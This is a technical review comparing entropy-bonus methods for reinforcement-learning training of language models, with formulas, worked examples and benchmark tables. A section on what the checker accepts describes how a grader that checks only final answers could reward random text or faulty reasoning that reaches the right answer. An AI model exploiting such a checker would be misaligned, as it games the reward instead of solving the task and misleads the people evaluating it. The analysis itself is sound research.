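The bonus more likely caused the loss by changing what the model learned during training, when it sampled at a temperature of 1, than by adding stray tokens to the test responses. Hu and colleagues tested at a temperature of 0.6, which would cut the unlikely tokens' combined probability in the example to about one in 100 million.

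### A large choice with few correct answers

Shen simulated a choice among 100,000 actions and found that the bonus helped only when at least ten actions were tied for best. Each response was a single action, so the simulation separates the effect of having many options from the effect of long responses.

The simulation is a poor model of probability moving away from a few good tokens, though. Shen draws most of the starting logits from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the policy starts with about 11.0 nats of entropy out of a possible 11.5 and is already almost uniform. The Qwen models in the experiments on entropy collapse started at 0.25 to 0.37 nats.

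The simulation mainly tests search. At the start of training, about one batch in 40 includes a best action when there are 15 of them, compared with one in 570 when there is only one. A bonus can prolong the search, but spreading probability over 100,000 actions does little to help find a best action.

### The survival argument

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, explain the bonus's poor results by the way small risks add up over a long response. Suppose the bonus moves a total probability $\varepsilon$ to invalid tokens at each step, and one such token ruins the response. A response of $T$ tokens then survives with probability

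$$(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

If the probability of sampling an invalid token at each step is $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a 1,000-token response has a 37% chance of containing no invalid tokens, and an 8,000-token response has a 0.03% chance. For half of all 8,000-token responses to contain none, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.00009. Spread evenly over 150,000 invalid tokens, that is a probability of about one in 1.7 billion for each.

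The weak point is the assumption that one bad token is fatal. Reasoning models often check their work, notice a mistake and go back. A misplaced word may also leave the mathematics intact. If the model recovers from a share $\rho$ of its errors, the survival probability becomes $(1-\varepsilon(1-\rho))^T$:

| Errors the model recovers from | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.03% |
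| 90% | 90% | 45% |
| 99% | 99% | 92% |

The argument depends heavily on the recovery rate, which Huang and colleagues don't measure. The formula also treats errors as independent, but one strange token may make another more likely, which would lower survival, or the model may return to normal text immediately.

### Changing the length limit

Huang and colleagues tested the role of length by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO under different limits on response length. They used two tasks: MATH, a collection of competition problems, and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that equals a target. These are the changes in accuracy compared with no bonus:

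| Task | Length limit | Coefficient 0.0001 or 0.001 | Coefficient 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 512 tokens | gain | – |
| MATH | 4,096 tokens or more | loss | loss |
| Countdown | 32 tokens | gain | −30.0 points |
| Countdown | 512 tokens | no gain | −64.1 points |

A mild bonus helps only when responses are short, which fits the survival argument. On Countdown at 512 tokens, accuracy was 64.1% without the bonus and almost zero with the strong bonus.

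However, response length does not easily explain the 30-point loss at the 32-token limit. Accuracy without the bonus was at most 64.1% at that limit, so the accumulation of errors over a response could explain the whole loss only if at least 2% of tokens were errors that ruined the answer. A model that makes such errors that often has already lost much of its ability to write sensible text, and would fail at any length.

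At a coefficient of 0.001, the effects were small even with long limits:

| Model and task | Length limit | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH | 8,192 tokens | 57.04% | 56.64% |
| 7B, MATH | 8,192 tokens | 73.52% | 73.66% |
| 1.5B, Countdown | 512 tokens | 64.12% | 63.20% |
| 7B, Countdown | 512 tokens | 72.38% | 72.60% |

The 1.5B model lost less accuracy on MATH than on Countdown, even though the length limit for MATH was 16 times as high. If its MATH responses averaged 1,000 tokens, a 0.4-point loss would correspond to only about seven extra fatal errors per million tokens. Either the bonus moved very little probability to bad tokens, or the model recovered from nearly all of them.

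When Huang and colleagues tested their models, they sampled each token only from the nucleus, the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 70%. If one token has a probability of 0.9, the model always picks it. Unlikely tokens could therefore appear in test responses only if the distribution had already become very flat. Small losses must come mainly from the bonus's effect on training, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

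The length limit is also an imperfect measure of response length, because many responses may end well before 4,096 tokens. Raising the limit changes the task too, by letting the model try more approaches. A cleaner test would hold the limit fixed and check whether the bonus hurts more on problems with longer solutions.

### How entropy explodes

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy exploded by step 40 of training with a bonus coefficient of 0.005, but not with 0.001. To investigate, Jiang and colleagues gave an AIME 2024 question to the original model and to the version saved at step 40 of the 0.005 run.

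The original model put nearly all the probability for its first token on a few sensible words. After entropy exploded, the distribution was almost uniform, and many meaningless tokens ranked near the top. Later in the response, the original model had high entropy at only a few positions, often at words such as "To", "Once" and "Then" that set the direction of the next step, whereas the exploded model had high entropy almost everywhere. The exploded model's text was mostly meaningless.

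Jiang and colleagues suggest a chain reaction, in which one uncertain token makes the next more uncertain. This could explain why the distributions flattened at later positions, but not at the first. The first token directly follows the prompt, which did not change, so its distribution can only have flattened because training changed the model's parameters.

The logit formula suggests how that can speed up. Suppose one token holds most of the probability and the 150,000 unlikely tokens share the rest. The combined push on the unlikely tokens is 0.002 when they hold 0.01% of the probability, 0.16 when they hold 1%, and 1.3 when they hold 10%. The bonus is therefore weak while the model is confident and becomes much stronger once the distribution begins to flatten.

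The reward normally holds this back, but it weakens as responses get worse. In the three-token example, moving a little probability from the likeliest token to an unlikely one adds about 18 nats of entropy per unit of probability moved. At $\lambda = 0.001$, that is worth 0.018 in the objective. If the unlikely token ruins the response, the cost per unit is the chance that the response would otherwise have been correct. When the loss gives both terms equal weight at each token, the bonus therefore outweighs the reward on prompts that the model solves less than about 2% of the time. At 0.005 the figure is 9%, and at 0.05 it is 92%. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation lowers these figures, because it gives rare successes more weight.)

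Longer responses make the problem worse if a single error makes a response wrong, since the same error rate per token leaves fewer correct responses. As accuracy falls, the reward counteracts the bonus on fewer prompts. Once every response in a group is wrong, GRPO provides no reward signal and only the bonus remains. That may be why a model can go from normal text to noise so quickly, and it suggests that such a model would rarely recover without intervention.

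Other experiments also found damage at high coefficients. In Hu and colleagues' training, a coefficient of 0.05 pushed the policy all the way to a uniform distribution. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at three strengths and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks:

| Coefficient | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 51.60% | 32.1% | 88.7% |
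| 0.01 | 51.71% | 34.2% | 88.7% |
| 0.03 | 51.10% | 31.4% | 87.0% |
| 0.05 | 47.23% | 21.6% | 86.5% |

At 0.05, the model lost a third of its accuracy on AIME 2024 but very little on the easier GSM8K. Both survival and a weak reward signal on hard prompts would explain this difference. But accuracy fell only from 11.0% to 10.8% on AIME 2025, which is just as hard as AIME 2024.

The same model remained stable with a bonus coefficient of 0.01 in this experiment, but its entropy exploded at 0.005 in Jiang and colleagues' training. Vocabulary size was the same in both, so it can't explain the difference, but Jiang and colleagues' looser upper clipping limit may.

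A sharp rise in entropy doesn't always ruin accuracy. When Shen ran the proposed method, AEnt, with a fixed coefficient, entropy rose sharply partway through training. The responses became longer and repeated the same reasoning, but test scores stayed close to those of the stable version, which suggests that an unlikely token doesn't always make the answer wrong.

### The effect on later tokens

The usual bonus also leaves out part of an early token's effect on entropy. A typical implementation samples a response, computes the entropy at each position and adjusts the parameters to raise it, treating the earlier text as fixed. But the same policy generated that text, and a different early token would have led to different positions with different entropies. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines entropy over whole responses separately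 from entropy at a given state.

Shen derives the exact gradient of the sequence entropy:

$$\nabla\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{h}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s_h)\sum_{t\ge h}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The inner sum runs from token $h$ to the end of the response, so each token gets credit for how unpredictable the rest of the text is. The per-token bonus keeps only the term $t = h$, so for the first token of a 1,000-token response, it drops the other 999 terms.

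Suppose the first token is either A, after which the rest of the response is fixed, or B, after which the model writes 100 tokens with 1 nat of entropy each. If A and B are equally likely, the per-token bonus has no effect on this choice, because the choice's entropy is already at its maximum. The exact gradient, however, raises B's logit with a strength of 25 ($0.5 \times 0.5 \times 100$).

Because of this omission, the per-token bonus does not reward an opening for leading to many different solutions, which is a disadvantage. But it also does not reward an opening for leading to endless vague text, so it lacks the incentive that led soft actor-critic to the wrong state in Zhang and colleagues' example.

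The per-token bonus is also much less dangerous than the static optimum for sequence entropy implies. In the earlier example, with 1,000 tokens and ten acceptable choices at each position, that optimum became almost entirely wrong at a coefficient of about 0.0001. If the per-token bonus is used and both terms are weighted equally at each token, a good policy can remain stable at much higher values of the coefficient $\lambda$. When the rest of the response is almost certain to be right, training settles where the odds of an unacceptable token at each position are about $15{,}000\,e^{-1/\lambda}$. These odds are around $10^{-39}$ at $\lambda = 0.01$. At 0.05 the errors add up to about 5% over the whole response, and at 0.06 they compound until nearly every response is wrong.

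This would explain why coefficients of 0.001 to 0.01 often do little harm, even in set-ups where the sequence-entropy optimum would be random text. The calculation assumes that the model already solves the problem. On prompts the model rarely solves, the bonus can outweigh the reward at a smaller coefficient.

Methods that credit early tokens for later ones must estimate that credit from samples. Fu and colleagues, whose method rewards variety only among correct responses, give every token in a response the same weight, based on the log-probability of the whole response. They point out that this shared weight does not identify which tokens mattered for the reasoning. Because the log-probability is a sum over all tokens, the weight also tends to be larger for longer responses, and dividing by length would change the objective.

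## Can the bonus be limited to selected words and positions?

Yes, four methods limit the entropy bonus to likely next tokens, and two of them also favour the positions where the model is least certain. In their inventors' tests, all four beat the plain bonus, and single-sample accuracy was 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. But limiting the bonus does not by itself stop entropy from exploding, and part of the gain comes from other features of the methods.

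### Entropy over a few tokens

All four methods start the same way. At each position, the trainer picks a set $S$ of likely tokens, rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one, and computes the entropy of the result:

$$\pi'(v) = \frac{\pi(v)}{\sum_{u\in S}\pi(u)}, \qquad H' = -\sum_{v\in S}\pi'(v)\log\pi'(v).$$

In the earlier distribution, three tokens have probabilities of 0.8985, 0.09 and 0.01, and 150,000 others share the remaining 0.0015. The most likely token falls just short of 90%, so the 90% nucleus contains the first two. Their probabilities sum to 0.9885. Dividing each by this sum gives 0.909 and 0.091, which contribute 0.087 and 0.218 nats to the entropy, or 0.305 in total.

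| Tokens counted | Entropy | Highest possible entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All 150,003 | 0.387 nats | 11.9 nats |
| Three (99% nucleus) | 0.358 nats | 1.10 nats |
| Two (90% nucleus) | 0.305 nats | 0.69 nats |

Using the smaller set changes the entropy very little but greatly reduces how much it can increase. Making every token in the vocabulary equally likely would add 11.5 nats, while making two tokens equally likely would add only 0.39.

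The rescaled entropy $H'$ depends only on the proportions inside the set, so it does not penalise a neural network for moving probability outside the set. The network can raise $H'$ by flattening the whole distribution, as a higher temperature would. The strength of the push towards flattening equals the variance of the log-probabilities, which is 1.10 for the full vocabulary, 0.62 for the three-token set and 0.44 for the two-token set. Restricting the bonus therefore removes only about half of the push. A nucleus also grows as the distribution flattens. At a temperature of 1.5, the 90% nucleus would include about 110,000 of the unlikely tokens.

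### Choosing tokens

TRE, short for trust region entropy, is the simplest of the four methods. Huang and colleagues tested two versions. TRE-K always uses the two most likely tokens, and TRE-P uses the 99% nucleus. Both multiply the rescaled entropy by $\log|\mathcal{V}|/\log|S|$, so that the maximum bonus is the same for a small set as for the full vocabulary.

For two tokens, that factor is about 17, so TRE-K's coefficient of 0.001 acts like 0.017 on the rescaled entropy. In the example, TRE-K raises the second token's logit 1.8 times as strongly as a plain bonus with a coefficient of 0.01. That plain bonus destroyed the model's accuracy on Countdown, the equation-building task, while TRE-K improved it by 2.2 points. This is good evidence that the harm came from which tokens the plain bonus made more likely, rather than from making the model less certain.

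A further experiment supports this. Huang and colleagues rewarded the model for lowering the probability of its most likely token, without restricting which other tokens gained that probability. Accuracy on Countdown fell from 64.1% to 60.8%.

The two versions of TRE behave differently when the model is confident. If one token has more than 99% of the probability, TRE-P's set contains only that token, so the bonus is zero. TRE-K still promotes the second most likely token, even where only one token makes sense. During Countdown training, the average probability of the most likely token fell to about 0.67 with TRE-K. With TRE-P it dipped early, then recovered to about 0.9, and with ordinary PPO it reached 0.99.

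Shen's AEnt combines a restricted token set with a coefficient that adjusts itself. Shen sets a target range for the rescaled entropy, such as 0.15 to 0.24 nats. The coefficient rises in proportion to the shortfall when entropy is below the range and falls when entropy is above it. At an entropy of 0.10 and an adjustment rate of 0.002, the coefficient would rise by 0.0001 in one step, for example from 0.0020 to 0.0021. Fixed limits keep the coefficient between 0.0006 and 0.009.

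AEnt may exclude far fewer tokens than TRE. Shen defines the set of tokens AEnt keeps as the top $1-p$ percent, with $p$ at 0.33 or 0.25. If this means a share of the vocabulary, $p = 0.33$ keeps about 100,000 tokens and lowers the entropy in the example only from 0.387 to 0.377. If it means a share of probability, AEnt keeps only the most likely token in the example. The first reading fits the target ranges better, because they go up to 0.62 nats and most positions would have almost no entropy under the second. If the first reading is right, it is doubtful that excluding useless tokens explains AEnt's gains.

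### Choosing positions as well

SIREN, from Jiang and colleagues, has three parts:

1. It computes the rescaled entropy within the nucleus at every position.
2. It keeps only the positions where this entropy is highest within each response, and averages over them to get $\overline{H}$.
3. It penalises the squared distance between $\overline{H}$ and its value $H_a$ at the start of training:

$$J' = J_{\text{PO}} - \beta\,(\overline{H}-H_a)^2.$$

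The penalty has the same gradient as an entropy bonus with a coefficient of $2\beta(H_a-\overline{H})$, so unlike an ordinary bonus, it changes strength as $\overline{H}$ changes. Jiang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.005. If $\overline{H}$ started at 1.0 nat and has fallen to 0.6, the coefficient is 0.004. If it has risen to 1.2, the coefficient is −0.002, and the penalty pushes entropy down.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, object that discarding positions outright may throw away useful information. They instead give each position a weight between 0 and 1. The weight comes from a score with two parts:

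$$s = \frac{H'}{\log|S|} + 0.3\cdot\frac{2\pi_2}{\pi_1+\pi_2},$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens. The first part measures how evenly probability is spread over the nucleus, and the second how close the runner-up is to the leader. With the two-token nucleus above, the score is 0.49. If the two tokens were equally likely, it would be 1.3. A position whose score is at the 80th percentile of its response gets a weight of one half, and positions with higher scores get more.

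PAEC then adds a fixed bonus on the weighted average entropy, and a squared penalty if that average falls below a set fraction of its early value. Unlike SIREN, it sets a lower limit on the average but no upper limit. The selection is fairly mild, since the average weight rose from about 0.32 to 0.45 during training.

### How large are the gains?

The inventors of all four methods compared them with ordinary training and with the plain bonus:

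| Method and model | Test | No bonus | Plain bonus | Selective bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEnt, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6 benchmarks | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| AEnt, distilled 1.5B | 6 benchmarks | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| SIREN, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5 benchmarks | 44.2% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| SIREN, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 5 benchmarks | 36.3% | 35.2% | 37.0% |
| SIREN, Llama 3.1-8B | 5 benchmarks | 7.3% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
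| TRE-P, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 57.0% | 56.6% | 58.3% |
| TRE-P, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Countdown | 64.1% | 63.2% | 67.0% |
| TRE-P, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH | 73.5% | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| TRE-P, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 72.4% | 72.6% | 75.3% |
| PAEC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 5 benchmarks | 30.3% | 31.1% | 32.7% |

These are all single-sample accuracies. The selective bonus was ahead in all ten comparisons, with a median gain of 1.9 points over no bonus. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain this, but tuning could explain part of it. Huang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues compared settings of their own methods on the same tests they used for their main results, and Jiang and colleagues tested the plain bonus with only one usable coefficient.

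Hu and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, also suggests a smaller benefit, since the model trained with their restricted bonus scored only 0.2 points higher on AIME 2024 than the one trained without a bonus.

The gains are larger with majority voting. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SIREN raised Maj@k from 48.7% to 54.6%, and solving seven more AIME questions accounts for 4.7 of those 5.9 points. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, PAEC raised Maj@k from 35.5% to 41.6%, and solving nine more questions across three AIMEs accounts for almost all of the gain.

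AEnt also reached GRPO's best score sooner. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it took 35 GPU-hours, 14 fewer than the plain bonus and 22 fewer than GRPO, and it kept improving until 69 GPU-hours. In the earlier comparison, the self-adjusting coefficient kept responses shorter than a constant one did but did not improve accuracy.

On the smaller model, KL-Cov, Cui and colleagues' method of penalising updates to high-covariance tokens, scored 58.2% on MATH and 66.5% on Countdown, both within half a point of TRE-P. On the 7B model, TRE-P led KL-Cov by 0.5 points on MATH and 1.9 on Countdown. Huang and colleagues also trained both models to write responses that a learned reward model scored highly. TRE-P raised the average reward from 3.24 to 3.88 on the smaller model and from 2.88 to 3.03 on the larger one.

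### Which parts of the methods matter?

Jiang and colleagues removed parts of SIREN and retrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B each time:

| Version | Single-sample accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full SIREN | 46.1% | 54.6% |
| No restriction on tokens | 43.1% | 49.2% |
| No restriction on positions | 44.0% | 48.9% |
| Neither restriction | 43.6% | 52.3% |
| Ordinary bonus in place of the squared penalty | 30.6% | 44.3% |
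| Dr. GRPO | 44.2% | 48.7% |

Most of the gain in majority accuracy doesn't require restricting the bonus to selected words or positions. A squared penalty that pulls entropy over the full vocabulary and all positions towards its starting level raised majority accuracy by 3.6 points, and adding both restrictions raised it by another 2.3. Adding only one restriction gave lower accuracy than adding neither. The two restrictions may work only in combination, or these differences may be mostly noise. The restrictions matter more for single-sample accuracy, where the squared penalty alone scored slightly below Dr. GRPO.

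Restricting an ordinary bonus to selected words and positions does not prevent an entropy explosion. Jiang and colleagues lowered the coefficient to 0.0001 for this run, and entropy still rose far too high. With the plain bonus over the full vocabulary, entropy did not explode even at a coefficient ten times as large. Averaging over only the most uncertain positions concentrates the bonus there, which may be why the restricted version was less stable. The model from the restricted run gave inconsistent answers but could still solve most MATH500 problems. A single response was correct 60% of the time, while the majority answer was correct 82% of the time.

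PAEC also lost accuracy with every change that Yang and colleagues tried:

| Version | Single-sample accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full PAEC | 32.7% | 41.6% |
| No entropy floor | 31.2% | 38.8% |
| No weighting of positions | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Weighting without the runner-up score | 31.6% | 38.0% |
| Weighting threshold at the 30th percentile | 30.6% | 36.6% |

Removing the runner-up score lowered accuracy slightly more than removing the weighting altogether. Removing part of the weighting should matter less than removing all of it, so the default version may have benefited from a lucky training run. With the lower threshold, which gives many more positions a substantial weight, PAEC did slightly worse than the plain bonus.

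### Using entropy to decide which tokens learn

Two other methods use entropy to choose where the reward signal should be strongest. One is the method of Cheng and colleagues, described earlier, which adds this amount to each token's advantage:

$$\psi_t = \min\left(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\right).$$

For GRPO, they use $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\kappa = 2$. The trainer treats $\psi_t$ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, so the model cannot increase its score by becoming less certain. With two correct responses in a group of eight, the advantages change as follows:

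| | Original advantage | Token entropy 0.36 nats | Token entropy 3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | +1.73 | +1.87 | +2.60 |
| Wrong response | −0.58 | −0.44 | −0.29 |

The added term gives uncertain tokens more reinforcement in correct responses and a smaller penalty in wrong ones. Reinforcing a token makes the model more certain at that position, so the term can lower entropy. After 2,000 steps, entropy was 0.17 nats with the term and 0.34 without it.

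In Cheng and colleagues' own tests, their method raised average Pass@1 on four benchmarks by 1.8 points with GRPO and 3.4 with PPO on Qwen2.5-7B, and by 1.8 with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the same three setups, Pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose by 3.3, 13.4 and 6.2 points, respectively. The plain bonus also raised GRPO's Pass@1 on Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.9 points, but the model's entropy spiked after step 1,500.

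This method lowered accuracy in all six of the later comparisons reported earlier, possibly because it works partly by producing longer responses. In Cheng and colleagues' training, responses kept growing after step 1,000, while the baseline's became slightly shorter. Jiang and colleagues stopped at step 714 and limited responses to 3,072 tokens, so their rerun could not have shown this late growth. But Fu and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens and still found losses. On the distilled 1.5B model, accuracy fell by 3.6 and 3.8 points on the two AIMEs and rose by 0.9 points on MATH500.

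Fu and colleagues tested two more methods. GTPO also uses entropy to adjust rewards, and the other method weakens the updates for some uncertain tokens. On the same model, they scored 7.3 and 4.9 points below GRPO, respectively. Since scores fell both when updates at uncertain tokens were strengthened and when they were weakened, the direction of the change may not be the main problem. The low scores could also be due to poorly tuned baselines.

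### Training on a fifth of the tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, go further and update the model only at the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. They first examined over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while solving AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth had more than 0.672. High-entropy tokens were often words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", while low-entropy tokens tended to finish a word or a mathematical expression. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because they seem to determine which way the reasoning goes.

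Compared with training on all tokens, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | about the same | about the same |
| Qwen3-14B | +5.2 points | +4.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | +7.7 points | +11.0 points |

Training on only the other 80% of tokens made the model much worse. Keeping 10% or 50% of tokens gave lower entropy and accuracy than keeping 20%.

The policy gradient partly explains this. The gradient on a sampled token's logit is its advantage times one minus its probability. If the token has a probability of 0.999, the gradient is a thousandth of the advantage, so skipping such tokens loses very little. But if the model samples a token with a probability of 0.001 at the same position, the gradient is nearly the full advantage. Wang and colleagues' rule discards that update too, whether the token was a mistake or a good choice.

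Other researchers found little benefit in smaller models. In Jiang and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single-sample accuracy fell from 44.2% to 43.3% and majority accuracy rose from 48.7% to 49.8%. Huang and colleagues measured changes of +0.1 points on MATH and −1.3 on Countdown for a 1.5B model, and +0.1 and +0.6 for a 7B model. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) reports that its selection rule, which combines entropy with the sampled token's probability, did better than the 80/20 rule at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. These results are consistent with the original ones, since Wang and colleagues also found no clear gain at 8 billion parameters. The gains they reported at 14 and 32 billion still need an independent test.

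*EARL* (2025) applied the same kind of selection to Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. These are the Pass@1 scores on the two parts of the VerilogEval benchmark:

| Share of tokens kept | Machine-written problems | Human-written problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72.7% | 48.8% |
| 80% | 70.5% | 47.3% |
| 60% | 69.4% | 47.6% |
| 40% | 67.8% | 42.3% |
| 20% | 72.9% | 49.6% |

Keeping the top 20% worked about as well as keeping everything, but keeping the top 40% was clearly worse. The top 40% includes all of the top 20%, so if the selection caused this drop, the extra tokens must be harmful in that run but harmless when training uses every token. Random differences between runs are a simpler explanation, and if they are that large, the 0.2- and 0.8-point gains at 20% are weak evidence of an improvement.

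### Does high entropy identify real choices?

High entropy means that several tokens are likely, but they may not lead to different reasoning. If a model is equally likely to write "since" or "because", the entropy is 0.69 nats, although the choice hardly matters. The tokens that SIREN selected most often included "Consider" and "product", but also "The" and "Answer". Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not measure how much a position influences the rest of the response.

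Wang and colleagues tested how much high-entropy positions matter by changing the sampling temperature separately at those positions and at the others. Lowering it at high-entropy positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it at the others. This difference is partly to be expected, because a lower temperature barely changes sampling where one token already has a probability of 0.999. The experiment shows that randomness at uncertain positions is useful, but not which of those positions are real forks in the reasoning.

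A more direct test would force the model to use each plausible token at a given position, sample many continuations, and compare their accuracy and problem-solving approaches. None of the selective methods does this during training, presumably because it would take a lot of compute.

### Unlikely tokens that are right

A restricted bonus does not directly raise the probability of a useful token outside the set. In the example, the 90% nucleus excludes the third token, which has a probability of 1%. If only that token begins a correct solution, the bonus raises the probability of a wrong alternative instead.

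The third token can still recover because the restriction applies to the bonus, not to sampling. About 8% of groups of eight responses would include it at that position, and GRPO would reinforce it if the answer were correct. Lowering the most likely token's probability also raises every other token's. If each token had its own logit, the third token's probability would initially grow about two thirds as fast as if it were in the set.

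Methods that compute entropy only over a nucleus of likely tokens can slow a collapse but cannot reverse a complete one, and recovery becomes harder as the model grows more confident. Once the likeliest token has more than 99% of the probability, the 99% nucleus contains only that token, so the rescaled entropy and its gradient are both zero. SIREN has the same limitation. If every nucleus shrank to one token, its squared penalty would be at its largest but would have no gradient to raise entropy again.

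A wider set includes more useful tokens but also more useless ones. For the 1.5B model on Countdown, TRE-P scored 67.0% with a 99% nucleus and 65.7% with a 99.9% nucleus, while a 90% nucleus often did worse than TRE-K. TRE-K's accuracy fell from 66.3% with two tokens to 65.0% with ten. The best width probably depends on the task, the model, and how far training has progressed.

### Plausible tokens that are wrong

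No choice of width prevents a sensible token from beginning a wrong solution. Fu and colleagues point out that correctness is a property of the whole response, so a model can keep its token entropy high by varying plausible words that all lead to wrong answers.

The harm depends on how often the model solves the problem. Suppose two tokens are plausible and only the first can lead to a correct answer. If the reward and the bonus have equal weight at each token, training settles where the odds in favour of the first token are $e^{q/\lambda}$, where $q$ is the chance of success after choosing it and $\lambda$ is the bonus's effective coefficient, which is 0.017 for TRE-K. If $q$ is 80%, the wrong token's probability is negligible. If $q$ is 2%, the wrong token keeps a probability of about 24%, so the bonus wastes the most attempts on problems where correct responses are already rare.

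## Can exploration be limited to correct solutions?

In theory, a bonus that counts only correct responses removes the conflict between entropy and accuracy, because the best policy then makes no errors and spreads its probability evenly over the correct responses. Most methods built on this idea beat GRPO in their inventors' tests, but they mainly reward unlikely wording, which is only loosely related to unusual reasoning.

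### An optimum without errors

VEPO, the method of Fu and colleagues, adds $\beta$ times what they call effective entropy to GRPO's objective:

$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{eff}}(\pi) = -\sum_y r(y)\,\pi(y)\log\pi(y).$$

This is the sequence entropy without the wrong responses, for which $r$ is zero. For a single prompt, the expected reward plus the bonus is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y)\,\big(1-\beta\log\pi(y)\big).$$

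A wrong response adds nothing to this sum. The sum's derivative with respect to the probability of a correct response is $1-\beta(1+\log\pi(y))$, which is positive at every probability below 1 if $\beta$ is at most 1. Moving probability from a wrong response to a correct one then always increases the sum. Splitting probability evenly among the correct responses gives the largest sum because $-\pi\log\pi$ is concave.

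With ten correct responses in a million and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the plain bonus is wrong 82% of the time, while the best policy under effective entropy is never wrong. The limit on $\beta$ matters in principle, because with one correct response and $\beta = 2$, the best policy under effective entropy gives that response a probability of only 61%. But the largest $\beta$ Fu and colleagues tried was 0.01.

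UCPO, from Lochab and colleagues, reaches the same optimum with a different objective:

$$J(\pi) = \log Z - \tau\,D_{\text{KL}}(u\,\|\,q).$$

Here $Z$ is the total probability of a correct response, $q(y) = \pi(y)/Z$ is the distribution among correct responses alone, and $u$ is the uniform distribution over them. Neither term can exceed zero, and both equal zero only if the policy is always correct and gives every correct response the same probability, so that policy is the optimum for every positive $\tau$.

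The KL term puts $u$ before $q$ so that the gradient raises all correct responses equally and lowers each in proportion to its current share. Reversing the order would amount to maximising the entropy of $q$. The gradient would then weight each response by its current probability, so a rare solution would have little effect.

### What the checker accepts

A policy spread evenly over all correct responses would almost always write random tokens and then state the right answer. This is because the checker usually grades only the final answer, so any text that ends with the right answer counts as correct. Suppose responses have 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 150,000, and the last ten state the answer. The first 990 can be anything, which gives $150{,}000^{990}$ accepted texts. Only $10^{1000}$ texts use one of ten sensible tokens at every position, which is a negligible share.

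Lochab and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by treating all responses that share a strategy as one solution, but their training formula uses the probabilities of individual responses. Real models don't learn to produce random text because a pretrained model practically never samples it, so training never reinforces it.

A more realistic worry is that the bonus encourages faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer. Fu and colleagues had the reasoning behind correct answers audited without revealing which method produced it. The reasoning was sound in 92.5% of cases for GRPO and 93.0% for VEPO, with a 95% interval for the difference of −3.7 to +4.7 percentage points. About 7% of correct answers therefore rested on faulty reasoning with either method, and VEPO did not detectably increase that share.

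The checker can also accept a wrong answer. If it wrongly rejects a share $\alpha$ of correct responses and wrongly accepts a share $\gamma$ of incorrect ones, the bonus becomes, on average,

$$\gamma\,\mathcal{H}_{\text{seq}} + (1-\alpha-\gamma)\,\mathcal{H}_{\text{eff}},$$

where $\mathcal{H}_{\text{seq}}$ is the ordinary sequence entropy. A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers thus brings back the plain bonus at a tenth of its strength. Fu and colleagues retrained the distilled 1.5B model with such a checker. GRPO's accuracy fell from 48.4% to 46.8% and VEPO's from 50.6% to 48.8%, so VEPO kept nearly all of its lead.

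### UCPO's weights

UCPO leaves GRPO's total reinforcement of correct responses unchanged and divides it differently. If $n$ responses in a group are correct, response $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\,\frac{1/q_i}{\sum_j 1/q_j},$$

where $q_i$ is its probability relative to the other correct responses in the group. The trainer multiplies its advantage by $n w_i$. Four correct responses with relative probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 give these values at $\tau = 0.5$:

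| Relative probability | $1/q_i$ | Share of the total | Weight | Advantage multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.4 | 3% | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 11% | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 43% | 0.34 | 1.36 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 43% | 0.34 | 1.36 |

At Lochab and colleagues' default of $\tau = 0.2$, the multipliers range only from 0.82 to 1.14.

This slows the narrowing of the model's range of correct solutions but does not reverse it. Suppose each solution has its own logit and $q_i$ measures how common the solution is. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, and UCPO preserves that sum. For any two correct solutions, the log-ratio of the likelier one's probability to the other's then grows about $1-\tau$ times as fast as under GRPO, or about 80% as fast at the default setting.

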